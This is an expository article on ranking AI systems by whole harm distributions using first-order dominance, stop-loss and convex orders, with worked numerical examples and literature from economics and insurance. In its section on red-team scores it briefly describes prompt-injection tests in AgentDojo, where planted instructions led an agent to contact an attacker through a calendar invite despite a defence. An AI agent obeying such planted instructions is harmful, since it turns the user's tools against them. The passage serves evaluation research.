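# Comparing AI harm distributions by stochastic dominance and convex order

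## Harm as a distribution, and what a single number leaves out

Stochastic dominance and convex order are criteria for comparing entire probability distributions. Economists developed the theory of stochastic dominance around 1970 to compare gambles over sums of money. The same mathematics can be used to compare AI systems, or classes of AI incident, by the harms that result. A developer choosing between two models usually looks at one number for each, such as the average loss or the share of attacks that succeed, but two models with the same number can affect people very differently.

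A harm distribution gives the probability that a system produces each level of harm. It combines severity, the size of the harm in one event, with frequency, how often harmful events happen. Uses in which nothing goes wrong count as zero harm. Without these zeros, a system that does damage once a year would look the same as one that does similar damage every hour.

### Three systems and one curve

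Suppose a use of system A causes 10 units of harm with probability 0.10, a use of system B causes 50 units with probability 0.02, and a use of system C causes 50 units with probability 0.01. All other uses cause no harm.

| System | Chance of any harm | Largest harm | Mean harm | Chance of harm above 5 | Chance of harm above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.02 | 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
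| C | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If every use is an attack by a tester, the first column is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful response of any severity. B is safer than A by this measure but less safe by the largest possible loss. The two have the same mean loss over all uses, including harmless ones.

All three numbers can be read from the curve of the exceedance probability, which is the probability that the harm is greater than x. It equals 1 − F(x), where the distribution function F(x) is the probability that the harm is at most x. Plotted against x, the curve is a single step for each system, 0.10 high and 10 wide for A, and 0.02 high and 50 wide for B. Its height at x = 0 is the chance of any harm, and it reaches zero at the largest loss. The mean is the area under the curve, because E[X] equals the integral of P(X > t) from t = 0 to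 infinity when the harm X is never negative. Both areas are 1, so A and B have the same mean harm.

Reading the same curve in the other direction gives a quantile. The 95% quantile is the smallest level that the harm stays at or below with probability at least 0.95. It is 10 for A and 0 for B, since 98% of B's uses are harmless. The 99% quantile is still 10 for A, but it is 50 for B. Even with this more careful summary, either system can look less harmful, depending on which percentage the analyst chooses.

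Engineers recognized this problem long before language models were red-teamed. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, described risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst one backwards produces a staircase much like the steps above. They objected to the formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a common nuisance, as it does with A and B. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, uses the expected value as its main definition but acknowledges that it does not show whether many small harms or a few large ones make up the total.

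Single numbers are still used, with some justification, because entire curves are hard to compare. *Risk Quantization by Magnitude and Propensity* (2021) points out that insurance and finance condense curves into a few quantities for this reason.

### When two systems cannot be ranked

Any two averages can be ranked, but two exceedance curves can cross, so that neither is lower everywhere. Under first-order dominance, the strictest of the criteria, X is no more harmful than Y if X's exceedance curve is nowhere above Y's. C is no more harmful than B by this rule, since its step is just as wide and half as high. A's curve starts above both of the others and ends below both, so the rule doesn't rank A against either.

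A rule of this sort is a partial order. If X ranks no worse than Y, and Y no worse than Z, then X ranks no worse than Z. Two systems that each rank no worse than the other must have the same distribution. But the rule does not rank every pair of systems.

The missing verdict is itself a finding. Let u be how bad a harm of 10 really is, and v how bad a harm of 50 is, with v larger than u. The expected badness of A is then 0.10u and that of C is 0.01v, so C is the worse system exactly when v is more than ten times u. Somebody who thinks a harm of 50 is five times as bad as a harm of 10 should choose C, and somebody who thinks it twenty times as bad should choose A. No amount of further data about the two systems would settle this, because the disagreement is about values. Between B and C no such question arises: C is better for every v above zero. The mean prefers C to A and C to B by the same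 margin, 0.5 against 1, and gives no hint that one of these conclusions depends on a judgement and the other does not. (The stop-loss and convex orders add an assumption about how badness grows with size, and so rank some further pairs.)

*Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) makes a similar case about medical treatments and training programmes. It plots distributions that have the same mean, though stochastic order holds for only some of them, and concludes that comparing means cannot show whether a new treatment is better than the old one.

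### Incident records and red-team scores

Data on AI harm come from incident records and from red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully.

An incident record can measure severity in a real unit, such as money or injuries. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, a 2012 study, plots exceedance curves for losses from nuclear incidents between 1957 and 2011, in five periods of 25 events each. Above about $30 million, the probability of exceeding a loss falls roughly as the loss to the power −0.7. If this pattern continued without limit, the mean loss, which is the area under the curve, would be infinite, and the average of the recorded losses would tend to climb as the records grew. Incident records usually contain only the events that went wrong, so they describe how bad incidents are but are poor evidence of how often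 they happen, unless somebody has also counted the uses that ended well.

Red-team tests do count the harmless cases, but they measure bad outputs, which may not lead to harm. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed evaluation framework not yet tested in practice, defines the expected loss from a given kind of failure as the probability of the failure, times the probability that it leads to harm despite the safeguards, times the average severity of that harm. A red-team score mainly helps estimate the first factor. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam et al., 2026) tries to account for more of what follows a bad output by weighting the severity of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals) by the likelihood that someone carries out the threat. The resulting score uses more information, but A and B would still tie because it is still a product of likelihood and severity.

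Most red-team studies report an attack success rate, which is cruder than a distribution of harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 report this rate and 21 report harm scores.

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, shows what an attack success rate can leave out. The paper uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles email, calendars and files while an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. Each run was graded from L0 (no harmful effect) to L6 (a chain of escalating harmful actions). One defence, which removes dangerous tools, cut the attack success rate for the model GPT-4o mini from 40% to 0%. In one run, however, the agent still reached the attacker by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event, and the benchmark did not count this as a success.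 A second defence, spotlighting, marks off untrusted text with delimiters. It lowered the success rate from 48% to 40%, and the share of runs at L4 or above, summed from the published shares, fell from 62% to 54%. But the number of runs at L5 or L6 rose from one to three. The curves with and without spotlighting therefore cross, as those of A and B do, although the crossing depends on a difference of two runs, with about 50 runs in each condition.

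An attack success rate also depends on which scores count as success. Wan and colleagues had a language model rate 1,040 responses to one attack from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as success and 1.3% when only a 5 did. It makes sense to report both rates, because they are two points on the exceedance curve and together show more of the distribution than either does alone.

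Comparing curves instead of single numbers would leave other faults in place. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and a rival 31%. The first figure counted the best of 392 responses to each prompt, and the second used a single response. A prompt that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98, so the two figures measure different things. The paper also gives an example of an uneven judge distorting a comparison. Two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other. The argument also applies to scores that aren't binary, since a judge that overrates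 the severity of one model's answers will raise that model's whole severity curve.

### Measured severity and ordered ratings

A loss of $50 is five times a loss of $10, but most severity scores for model outputs are ratings on an ordered scale, where the numbers indicate only which level is worse. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses five World Health Organization classes, from no harm to death. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades outputs as negligible, low, moderate or high, on a scale that combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is.

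Averaging such ratings means choosing numbers for the levels, and the choice can decide the result. Economists have debated this problem in happiness surveys. Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that researchers can almost never rank two groups by average happiness from a few ordered answers without strong assumptions. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, think the danger is overstated. In American data, scoring the three answers 1, 2 and 3 makes average happiness fall slightly as national income rises. The effect vanishes when the scores are 1, 2 and 2.47, and it changes sign if the top gap shrinks further, though the reversed effect is never statistically significant. Kaiser and Vendrik argue mainly that people seem to use such scales in a roughly linear way, so the scorings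 that reverse a finding are mostly implausible.

That defence does not transfer well to harm. It rests on evidence about how people report their feelings, and hardly anyone would claim that the step from mild to moderate harm is as large as the step from severe harm to death.

Comparing whole distributions avoids having to assign numbers to ordered levels. In one of Bond and Lang's examples, 20% of the first group are very happy, 25% are pretty happy and 55% are not too happy. In the second group, the shares are 15%, 30% and 55%. Any scoring that respects the order gives the first group the higher average. For harm, Srivastava similarly recommends reporting the probability of reaching level k or worse instead of averaging ordered levels.

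However, if the levels are ranges of an underlying continuous quantity, the comparison also depends on how that quantity is distributed within each level. Bond and Lang fit normal curves to the same example and get an average of −0.18 for the first group and −0.14 for the second, which reverses the order. *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data* (2025) states that dominance in the underlying quantity implies dominance in the ratings, so ratings can refute a claim that one group dominates in underlying severity but cannot prove it.

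### From a sample to a conclusion

The probabilities for A, B and C are never known in practice, although the discussion so far has assumed that they are. The population is the full distribution of outcomes that a system would produce under stated conditions, and the sample is the few outcomes that somebody observed. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that an observed attack success rate is only an estimate, and that the comparison that matters is between the population values.

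When harms are rare, the two can differ widely. In 100 independent uses, the probability of no harm is 0.98^100, or about 13%, for B and about 37% for C. A tester who runs 100 trials of each could see no harm from B and a disaster from C, and so rank them in the wrong order.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim about the populations that is rejected only if the data are strong evidence against it. The size of a test is the probability that it rejects a true null hypothesis, which researchers commonly hold to 5%, and its power is the probability that it rejects a false one. In the spotlighting result, one run reached the worst levels before the defence and three did after. If the defence made no difference and the runs were independent, four such runs would split at least that unevenly about 62% of the time. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the episodes which spotlighting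 failed to stop became more dangerous. That may be true, but these counts are no evidence for it, and a test on so few severe events has very little power, so it could not rule the claim out either.

The choice of null hypothesis changes what the result of a dominance test means. *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data* considers both options. When dominance is the null, failing to reject it may show only that the sample was small. Rejecting a null of non-dominance is positive evidence that one system is no more harmful than the other at any threshold, but it takes much more data. An inconclusive test does not show that the two systems cannot be ranked, which is a claim about the populations and would hold at any sample size.

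When a statistic measures the gap between two whole curves, there is often no formula for how much it varies from sample to sample. The bootstrap estimates this variation by resampling the data. From 100 observed outcomes, a computer draws 100 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the statistic. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the results approximates the spread that new samples from the population would show. The bootstrap can only reuse outcomes in the original sample, so if 100 trials of system B happened to produce no harm, every bootstrap sample would consist of 100 zeros and the estimated uncertainty about B's harm would be zero.

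## The criteria: first-order dominance, stop-loss order and convex order

First-order dominance cannot rank systems A and B, because their exceedance curves cross. The stop-loss order and the convex order both rank B's harm (50 units with probability 0.02) as more extreme than A's (10 units with probability 0.10), even though the means are equal.

Stop-loss order and convex order both start from the stop-loss transform, E[(X − t)+], which is the expected harm in excess of a threshold t. Here (X − t)+ means X − t if that is positive and zero otherwise. The name comes from insurance. Under a stop-loss contract, the insurer pays only the part of a loss above an agreed amount t, and the transform is the expected payment (Guéant, 2026, *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One*). The transform is also the area under the exceedance curve to the right of t, so at t = 0 it equals the mean.

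X is no more harmful than Y in the stop-loss order if X's stop-loss transform is nowhere higher than Y's. Mathematicians also call this relation the increasing convex order. The convex order is the stop-loss order restricted to distributions with equal means, so it compares only their spread.

A's transform is 0.10 × (10 − t) up to t = 10 and zero after that. B's is 0.02 × (50 − t) up to t = 50 and zero after that. C's is half of B's at every t.

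| Threshold t | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's stop-loss transform starts at the same value as B's and is never above it, so A is below B in the convex order. The transforms of A and C cross at about t = 5.6, so A and C can't be ranked by the stop-loss order.

If one exceedance curve is nowhere above another, the area under it to the right of any point is no larger either. First-order dominance therefore implies the stop-loss order, provided the means are finite. The convex order implies the stop-loss order by definition. (*On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean*, a 2025 paper, extends the convex order to distributions without finite means.) The convex order requires equal means, and two distributions with the same mean are comparable by first-order dominance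 only if they are identical (Baringhaus and Grübel, 2009, *Nonparametric two-sample tests for increasing convex order*).

The transforms also determine whether first-order dominance holds. *Separation Theorems for Increasing Convex and Weak 3-Convex Orders* (Su, Guan and colleagues, 2026) restates a known lemma that X is below Y in first-order dominance exactly when Y's transform minus X's never increases as t rises. The gap between B and C shrinks steadily from 0.5 to zero, so first-order dominance holds for that pair. It fails for B and A because their gap grows from zero to 0.8 at t = 10 before it shrinks.

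### Gains, losses and a change of sign

Economics texts usually state these criteria for gains, where bigger is better. In that setting, X second-order dominates Y if E[u(X)] is at least E[u(Y)] for every increasing concave utility function u. Concave means that each extra unit of gain adds no more utility than the one before.

Second-order dominance, which ranks gains, can also rank harms if a loss is treated as a negative gain. Guan, Huang and Wang (2024) state in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* that X is no more harmful than Y in the stop-loss order exactly when −X second-order dominates −Y. The change of sign turns an increasing concave function u(x) into −u(−x), which is increasing and convex, so each extra unit of harm counts at least as much as the one before. For monetary losses, anyone with an increasing concave utility of wealth will weakly prefer the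 loss that is lower in the stop-loss order, given the same starting wealth.

The correct comparison for harms doesn't rank A and C, but an analyst who forgets the change of sign can get a ranking anyway. Suppose the analyst feeds the raw harms into a program that checks second-order dominance for gains. One form of that criterion compares E[min(X, t)] at every t, and A's value is higher throughout, so the program reports that A dominates C. An analyst who takes "dominates" to mean "is better than" would then choose A.

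These orders can be identified more safely by their formulas than by their names. Fernández-Ponce, Ortega and Pellerey, for example, list "second stochastic dominance" as another name for the increasing convex order, which is the order for losses. The stop-loss order accumulates probability from the high end of the scale, whereas second-order dominance for gains accumulates it from the low end.

### Why thresholds, valuations and expected shortfall agree

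One can also define the orders by how people value harm instead of by thresholds. A harm valuation v assigns a badness v(x) to each amount of harm x. *Stochastic dominance of sums of risks under dependence conditions*, a 2025 paper, gives all three definitions. First-order dominance requires E[v(X)] ≤ E[v(Y)] for every increasing v, the stop-loss order requires it for every increasing convex v, and the convex order requires it for every convex v. The stop-loss order ranks more pairs than first-order dominance because the inequality has to hold for fewer valuations.

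Checking all thresholds is equivalent to checking all increasing convex valuations. One direction is easy because (x − t)+, which is flat up to t and then rises in a straight line, like a hinge, is itself increasing and convex. For the other direction, *The sharp one-dimensional convex sub-Gaussian comparison constant* (2026) uses a standard result that every convex function is a straight line plus a weighted mix of hinges, with no negative weights. If X has the lower expected value for every hinge, it also has the lower expected value for the mix.

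The valuation v(x) = x + 2(x − 10)+ gives each unit up to 10 a weight of 1 and each unit beyond 10 a weight of 3. Its expected value is the mean plus twice the transform at t = 10, which is 1 + 0 = 1 for A and 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 for B. Calculating B's value directly gives the same result, since v(50) = 130 and 0.02 × 130 = 2.6.

The choice between A and C depends on whether a harm of 50 is more than ten times as bad as a harm of 10, which is true under only some convex valuations. A is no worse than B if a harm of 50 is at least five times as bad as a harm of 10. Every increasing convex valuation with v(0) = 0 meets this condition, because 10 is a fifth of the way from 0 to 50.

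Expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst share p of cases, gives a third form of the same order. People in finance also call it CVaR or tail value at risk, and often quote 1 − p, so "the 95% level" refers to the worst 5%. In the worst 1% of uses, A averages 10 units and B averages 50. In the worst 5%, A still averages 10, while B averages 20 because only 2% of its uses are harmful. For the worst 10% or any larger share, the two averages are equal, since the share includes every harmful use of either system.

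Guan and colleagues rely on the fact that X is no more harmful than Y in the stop-loss order exactly when X's expected shortfall is no higher at any p. To see why, write ES_p(X) for the expected shortfall and take any threshold t. Averaged over all cases, the worst share p contributes p × (ES_p(X) − t) relative to the threshold. This can never be more than the stop-loss transform at t, which counts every excess above t and subtracts nothing for cases below it. The two are equal when the worst share consists of exactly the cases above t. So if X has the lower shortfalls, choosing p = P(X > t) gives

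E[(X − t)+] = p(ES_p(X) − t) ≤ p(ES_p(Y) − t) ≤ E[(Y − t)+].

The converse follows from the same bound, with t set to the point where Y's worst share begins. The comparison has to hold at every level because the ranking can change between levels. A has a lower average harm than C over the worst 1% of cases (10 against 50) but a higher one over the worst 10% (10 against 5).

Another way to express the stop-loss order leaves the sizes of harms alone and adjusts their probabilities. A distortion risk measure replaces each exceedance probability q with g(q) before taking the area under the curve. When g is concave, rare events get relatively more weight. *Sharp convex bounds on the aggregate sums* (2016) cites the result that one distribution is below another in stop-loss order exactly when every concave distortion gives it a score that is no higher. With g(q) = √q, for example, A scores 10 ×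 √0.10, or about 3.2, and B scores 50 × √0.02, or about 7.1. Someone who counts every unit of harm equally but is especially wary of rare events would therefore still prefer A.

### Building B out of A

Strassen's theorem of 1965 implies that X is below Y in the convex order exactly when one can pair their outcomes so that, given any outcome of X, the average of Y equals that outcome. In other words, Y is X plus a gamble whose average is zero, whatever the outcome of X. In the pairing for A and B, B causes no harm whenever A causes none. When A causes 10 units, B causes 50 with probability 1/5 and none with probability 4/5, which averages 10. B is therefore harmful with probability 0.10 × 1/5 = 0.02, as required.

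For distributions with finitely many outcomes, Guéant writes the search for such a pairing as a linear programme, which a standard solver can handle. In the pairing for the stop-loss order, the average of Y given X only has to be at least X. In the pairing for first-order dominance, Y is never below X.

Su and colleagues give a new proof of part of a classical theorem, which states that X is below Y in the stop-loss order exactly when there is a Z such that X is below Z in first-order dominance and Z is below Y in the convex order. Every comparison in the stop-loss order therefore splits into two steps, an increase in harm and an increase in spread. (The steps can also come in the opposite order, with a different Z.) Suppose a new system causes 8 units of harm with probability 0.10. It is below A in first-order dominance, and A is below B in the convex order, so the new system is below B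 in the stop-loss order.

A looser condition is sometimes easier to check. Guan and colleagues show that adding a change Z to a harm W moves it up the stop-loss order if, for every x, the average of Z is at least zero among cases where W was at least x. For example, a software update might take one unit off each minor incident and add one unit to each severe one, where the two kinds are equally common. This change isn't a fair gamble at each level of harm, so Strassen's pairing does not apply to it directly. But the average change is positive among severe incidents and zero over all incidents, so the update makes the distribution worse in the convex order.

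Economists know the convex order mainly from *Increasing Risk*, in which Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) asked when one random quantity is "more variable" than another with the same mean. They considered four answers: it equals the other plus noise, every risk-averse person prefers the other, it has more weight in the tails, or it has a higher variance. They showed that the first three give the same partial order, but the variance criterion does not.

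Rothschild and Stiglitz's version of "more weight in the tails" is the mean-preserving spread, which moves probability outwards from the middle of a distribution without changing the mean. A becomes B when its probability of 0.10 at harm 10 is split, with 0.08 moving down to 0 and 0.02 moving up to 50. The downward move lowers the mean by 0.8, and the upward move raises it by the same amount. This spread changes the probability at three points, whereas Rothschild and Stiglitz defined theirs with four. Petrakis and Rasmusen (1992) showed that a spread of either kind can be built from two of the other.

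Rothschild and Stiglitz made a mistake when constructing a sequence of spreads between two distributions. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) corrected it in a comment and found that all the paper's conclusions still hold. *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk* (Abe, 2024) gives a more direct construction for gambles with finitely many outcomes.

Variance gives a different answer because it can rank any two distributions, including ones that reasonable people would rank differently. For example, a system that causes 9 units of harm with probability 0.10 and 100 units with probability 0.001 has a mean of 1, the same as B. Its variance is about 17 and B's is 49, so by variance it is safer than B. But it can cause 100 units of harm, which B cannot, and its stop-loss transform is higher than B's above t = 47.4. A person who cares enough about the very worst outcomes would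 choose B.

Establishing the stop-loss order often doesn't require calculating transforms. The Karlin–Novikov criterion of 1963, which *Variance Contracts* (2020) describes as a useful way to verify the order, uses only the means and the point where the exceedance curves cross. Suppose X's mean is no higher than Y's, and the curves cross once, with X's curve above Y's before the crossing and below it afterwards. Then X is no more harmful than Y in the stop-loss order. This is because Y's transform minus X's starts at zero or above, rises until the crossing and then falls towards zero, so it can't become negative.

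A and B satisfy the criterion because their means are equal and their curves cross once, at 10. A and C also cross once, but they fail the criterion because A has the lighter tail and the higher mean. Baringhaus and Grübel apply the criterion to smooth curves with exceedance probabilities exp(−x²) and exp(−x). The first curve is higher until x = 1 and lower afterwards, and its mean is lower (about 0.89, compared with 1), so it is below the second in the stop-loss order. Curves that cross more than once can still be ordered, because two spreads in succession can produce several crossings.

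### Units and recoding

Suppose the records for A and B contain only severity levels, with a harm of 10 coded as 1 and a harm of 50 coded as 2. The exceedance curves keep their heights, but the steps are now 1 and 2 wide. A's mean is 0.10 and B's is 0.04. The stop-loss transforms are 0.10 × (1 − t) and 0.02 × (2 − t) until each reaches zero. They cross at t = 0.75, so the two systems become incomparable in stop-loss order even though their behaviour has not changed.

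First-order dominance does not have this problem. If a recoding g is strictly increasing, a harm is above x exactly when its code is above g(x), so the thresholds change but the probabilities do not. Every increasing convex recoding preserves the stop-loss order, because an increasing convex valuation of the codes is then also an increasing convex valuation of the original harms. No other increasing recoding preserves the order for every pair of distributions. Rothschild and Stiglitz observed that their order picks out exactly the concave functions, and changing the sign gives the matching statement for convex ones. If g is not convex, some pair ranked by the stop-loss order will therefore have recoded means in the opposite order.

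Changing the harm scale breaks the convex order even more easily, because that order requires equal means. Squaring the harms keeps A below B in the stop-loss order but changes the means to 10 and 50, so the convex order no longer applies. Changing currency, or switching from dollars to thousands of dollars, preserves all three orders.

Taking logarithms of the harms can change the stop-loss order. People often plot losses by order of magnitude. If each harm were replaced by the logarithm of one plus the harm, A would have a mean of 0.24 and B a mean of 0.08, so A would look more harmful on average and the stop-loss order between them would no longer hold.

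A stop-loss order found on the logarithmic scale also holds for the original losses, if their means are finite, because undoing a logarithm is a convex operation. Similarly, a stop-loss order found on severity codes 1, 2, 3 and so on also holds for the underlying harm if every event at a level causes the same amount of harm and each step up the scale adds at least as much harm as the step below it. Finding no order on the codes does not rule out an order on the underlying harm, as A and B show.

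When harms come in more than one unit, such as money and injuries, comparing their weighted totals is not enough, even if every possible weight is tried. Guéant discusses a counterexample by the mathematician Iosif Pinelis, in which every weighted total is in convex order but the pairs of quantities are not. With suitable numbers, it applies to harms. Let X be (30, 0), (0, 30) or (30, 30) with equal probability, where the entries are two kinds of harm. Let Y be (20, 20) with probability 1/2, and (0, 0), (60, 0) or (0, 60) with probability 1/6 each. X's total is less spread out than Y's for any choice of weights. Now let the badness of (x, y) be the largest of x, y and 2x + 2y − 60. This valuation is increasing and convex, but its average is 40 for X and 30 for Y.

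### Frequency, severity and total harm

Incident data often include the number of incidents and the severity of each one. We can compare counts and severities separately if the severities are independent of one another and of the number of incidents. Let M and N be the numbers of incidents that two systems cause in a month. Suppose that, in the stop-loss order, M is below N and the severity of an incident with the first system is below that with the second. Bérard and Juillet (2019), in *A Coupling Proof of Convex Ordering for Compound Distributions*, show that the first system's total harm is then below the second's in the same order.

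One system causes exactly one incident a month, and another causes none or two with equal probability. Each incident independently causes a loss of 10 or 30, also with equal probability. Both systems have an average monthly loss of 20. But the expected excess over 30 is zero for the first system and 6.25 for the second, which has a 1/4 chance of a loss of 40 and a 1/8 chance of a loss of 60.

The standard proof uses a convex valuation of total harm. When harms are never negative, each extra incident adds at least as much badness on average as the one before, because it comes on top of a larger total. Expected badness is therefore a convex function of the number of incidents, so a count that is lower in the stop-loss order gives lower expected badness. The proof then replaces the lower severities with the higher ones, which can only move the total up the order.

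The harms must be non-negative. Bérard and Juillet give an example with the same two counts (always one event, or zero or two with equal probability), in which each event is equally likely to have a value of −1 or +1. The average absolute value of the total is 1 with the single event and 1/2 with the variable count, so the system with the more variable count no longer has the more variable total. An analyst who subtracts the benefits of AI use from its harms before adding up could run into this problem.

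The theorem applies to B and C because their severities are the same and C does harm half as often. It doesn't apply to A and B, because A does harm more often but B does more harm each time. A is still below B in the stop-loss order, so two systems' totals can be ordered even when one has more frequent incidents and the other has more severe ones. If incidents tend to be more severe in months when there are more of them, the independence assumption fails and the total has to be analyzed directly.

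### Should large harms count for more than their size?

Everything the stop-loss order adds to first-order dominance depends on the premise that valuations of harm are convex. The case for this premise is strongest for money, because a dollar matters more to someone who has fewer of them (concave utility of wealth). A household that loses $50,000 may lose its home, whereas five households that lose $10,000 each may only have to cut back for a few years.

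Insurance pricing has the same assumption built in. *Some Inequalities for Stop-Loss Premiums*, the 1977 paper by Buhlmann, Gagliardi and colleagues that introduced the stop-loss ordering of risks, calculates premiums from an increasing convex valuation of losses. The premium equals the expected loss if the valuation is a straight line, but if it curves upwards, the premium is higher for a variable loss than for a certain one of the same average size, so B would cost more to insure than A. Limited capacity to respond is another argument for convexity. If 50 casualties arrive in one night at a hospital that can treat 10, it may lose patients it could otherwise have saved.

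The premise looks much less attractive when the unit is a person. If every death is equally bad, 50 deaths in one event are exactly as bad as 10 deaths in each of five events. Under the valuation x + 2(x − 10)+ from above, a system that kills 10 people with probability 0.12 has an expected badness of 1.2, compared with 2.6 for B, so it ranks as better than B. But over a million uses it would kill about 1.2 million people, and B about 1 million. Somebody who counts each life equally needs only the mean, and can reasonably ask why 200,000 more people should die to avoid having the deaths come in large groups.

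Such a person can still accept the stop-loss order. A straight line counts as convex, so whenever X is below Y in the stop-loss order, X's mean is no higher than Y's. But they would reject treating the convex order as a reason to prefer A to B, and they would not wait for the stop-loss order to rank A and C when C has half A's expected harm.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the unit of severity already includes. A convex valuation of dollar losses can account for the greater hardship that large losses bring. But if severity already measures how badly people's lives go, a convex valuation made for that reason would count the hardship twice. An extra penalty for large events would then need another justification, such as the damage disasters do to institutions.

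The comparison also depends on whether the valuation applies to each event or to the total harm from many events. Over a million independent uses, A and B would each cause about a million units of harm, with a standard deviation of 3,000 for A and 7,000 for B. Unless the valuation of the total is very sharply curved, it will rate A and B almost equally. The case for preferring A is therefore much stronger if large harms are disproportionately worse for the people involved in each event, or if failures are correlated and so don't average out.

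Some parties have reason to value harm in the opposite way. A company whose liability is capped at 20 units per incident would expect to pay 1 unit under A but only 0.4 under B, because it would pay only 20 of B's 50 units. A capped cost is a concave function of harm, so the company would prefer B, which the stop-loss order ranks as more harmful.

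## Ranking harms when the curves cross

The stop-loss order does not rank A (10 units of harm with probability 0.10) against C (50 units with probability 0.01). C has half of A's mean harm, but its stop-loss transform, the expected harm in excess of t, is higher for t between about 5.56 and 50. Which is better therefore depends on how much weight large harms get. If a harm of x units is valued at x + kx², A's expected badness is 1 + 10k and C's is 0.5 + 25k, so C is better when k is less than 1/30 and A is better when k is greater.

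Crossings like this are common. X is no more harmful than Y in the stop-loss order only if its mean and worst case are both no larger than Y's. If one system has the higher mean and the other has the larger worst case, the order can't rank them, however strongly the rest of the comparison favors one of them. Suppose one system causes 50 units of harm in half of its uses and another causes 51 units once in a million uses. Almost anybody would choose the second, but its transform is higher between 50 and 51, so the order doesn't rank it as less harmful.

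The same thing happens in real wage data. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral, 2024) cites an American study that could not establish first- or second-order dominance between men's and women's wages in 12 of the years from 1976 to 2013. In some years the curves crossed at the very lowest wages, although men earned more almost everywhere else. In Spanish data for 2018, the curves for full-time workers aged 20 to 29 cross twice, but less than 0.1% of the area between them is on the unexpected side.

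### Almost dominance

Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, proposed ignoring sufficiently small violations of dominance. They compared one dollar for certain with a gamble that pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. Neither dominates the other, because somebody might value the first dollar and nothing beyond it. They called such preferences extreme and excluded them, though they conceded that nobody will ever know whether such an investor exists.

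Under their first-order rule, applied to harms, X is almost no more harmful than Y, at a tolerance ε below 1/2, if the area where X's exceedance curve is above Y's is at most a fraction ε of the total area between the curves. A's curve is 0.09 higher than C's over the first 10 units, an area of 0.9. C's is 0.01 higher over the next 40 units, an area of 0.4. So 0.4/1.3, or 30.8%, of the area counts against the claim that C is no more harmful than A.

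Leshno and Levy proved that almost dominance at tolerance ε is equivalent to agreement among everyone who counts no unit of harm more than 1/ε − 1 times as much as any other. At a tolerance of 30.8%, this limit is 2.25. We can check this figure because C is the worse system only if a harm of 50 is more than ten times as bad as a harm of 10. If the first 10 units count for 1 each and the next 40 for 2.25 each, a harm of 50 has a badness of 100, exactly ten times that of a harm of 10.

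As the tolerance approaches 1/2, only valuations that count every unit of harm equally remain, and the rule becomes a comparison of means. At any smaller tolerance, the system that almost dominates must have the lower mean, unless the two distributions are identical.

Leshno and Levy used the rule to address an old dispute about whether long-term investors should hold more stocks. In their example, stocks return 5% with probability 0.1 and 12% otherwise, and bonds return 7% or 9%. The share of the area that counts against stocks falls from 9.5% after one period to 0.5% after ten, but never reaches zero. Total harm behaves similarly when uses are independent. Over 100 uses, the share that counts against C falls from 30.8% to just over 1%. This favours C only if the valuation applies to total harm rather than to each event.

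Under a single tolerance, a violation among minor harms counts the same as one among catastrophes. *Generalized Families of Fractional Stochastic Dominance* (2023) lets the tolerance vary with the size of the outcome. If an analyst set it at 10% for harms above 10 units, C would no longer almost dominate A, because the whole violation is in that range and would count nine times.

The violation share also depends on how harms are scored. *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018) argues that a measure of departures from first-order dominance should stay the same under any increasing rescaling, as dominance does. The violation share doesn't, because it is a ratio of areas. Coding A's harm as 1 and C's as 2 lowers the share against C from 30.8% to 10%, and coding them as 1 and 20 raises it to 68%. For ordered severity ratings, a tolerance is therefore meaningful only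 once someone has justified the numbers assigned to the levels.

### The correction for the stop-loss order

Leshno and Levy also proposed a rule for second-order dominance, which for harms corresponds to the stop-loss order. They meant it to identify rankings shared by all convex valuations whose curvature at any level of harm is at most 1/ε − 1 times the curvature at any other level. But the rule still measured areas between the ordinary distribution curves, and the theorem behind it turned out to be false.

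*Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) gives a counterexample to the 2002 rule. One gamble pays 2 with probability 3/4 and 5 with probability 1/4, and the other pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 3 with probability 3/4. Under the rule, the first gamble almost dominates at a tolerance of 20%, yet the second has a higher expected value under a utility function permitted at that tolerance. The same fault appears with A and C. The 2002 rule favours C at a tolerance of 30.8%, but the valuation x² is permitted at every tolerance, and its average is 25 for C and 10 for A.

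Tzeng and colleagues corrected the rule by measuring the area between the integrated curves, which for harms are the stop-loss transforms. They also kept the requirement that the favoured option's mean be no worse. In their counterexample, the corrected violation share is 37.5%.

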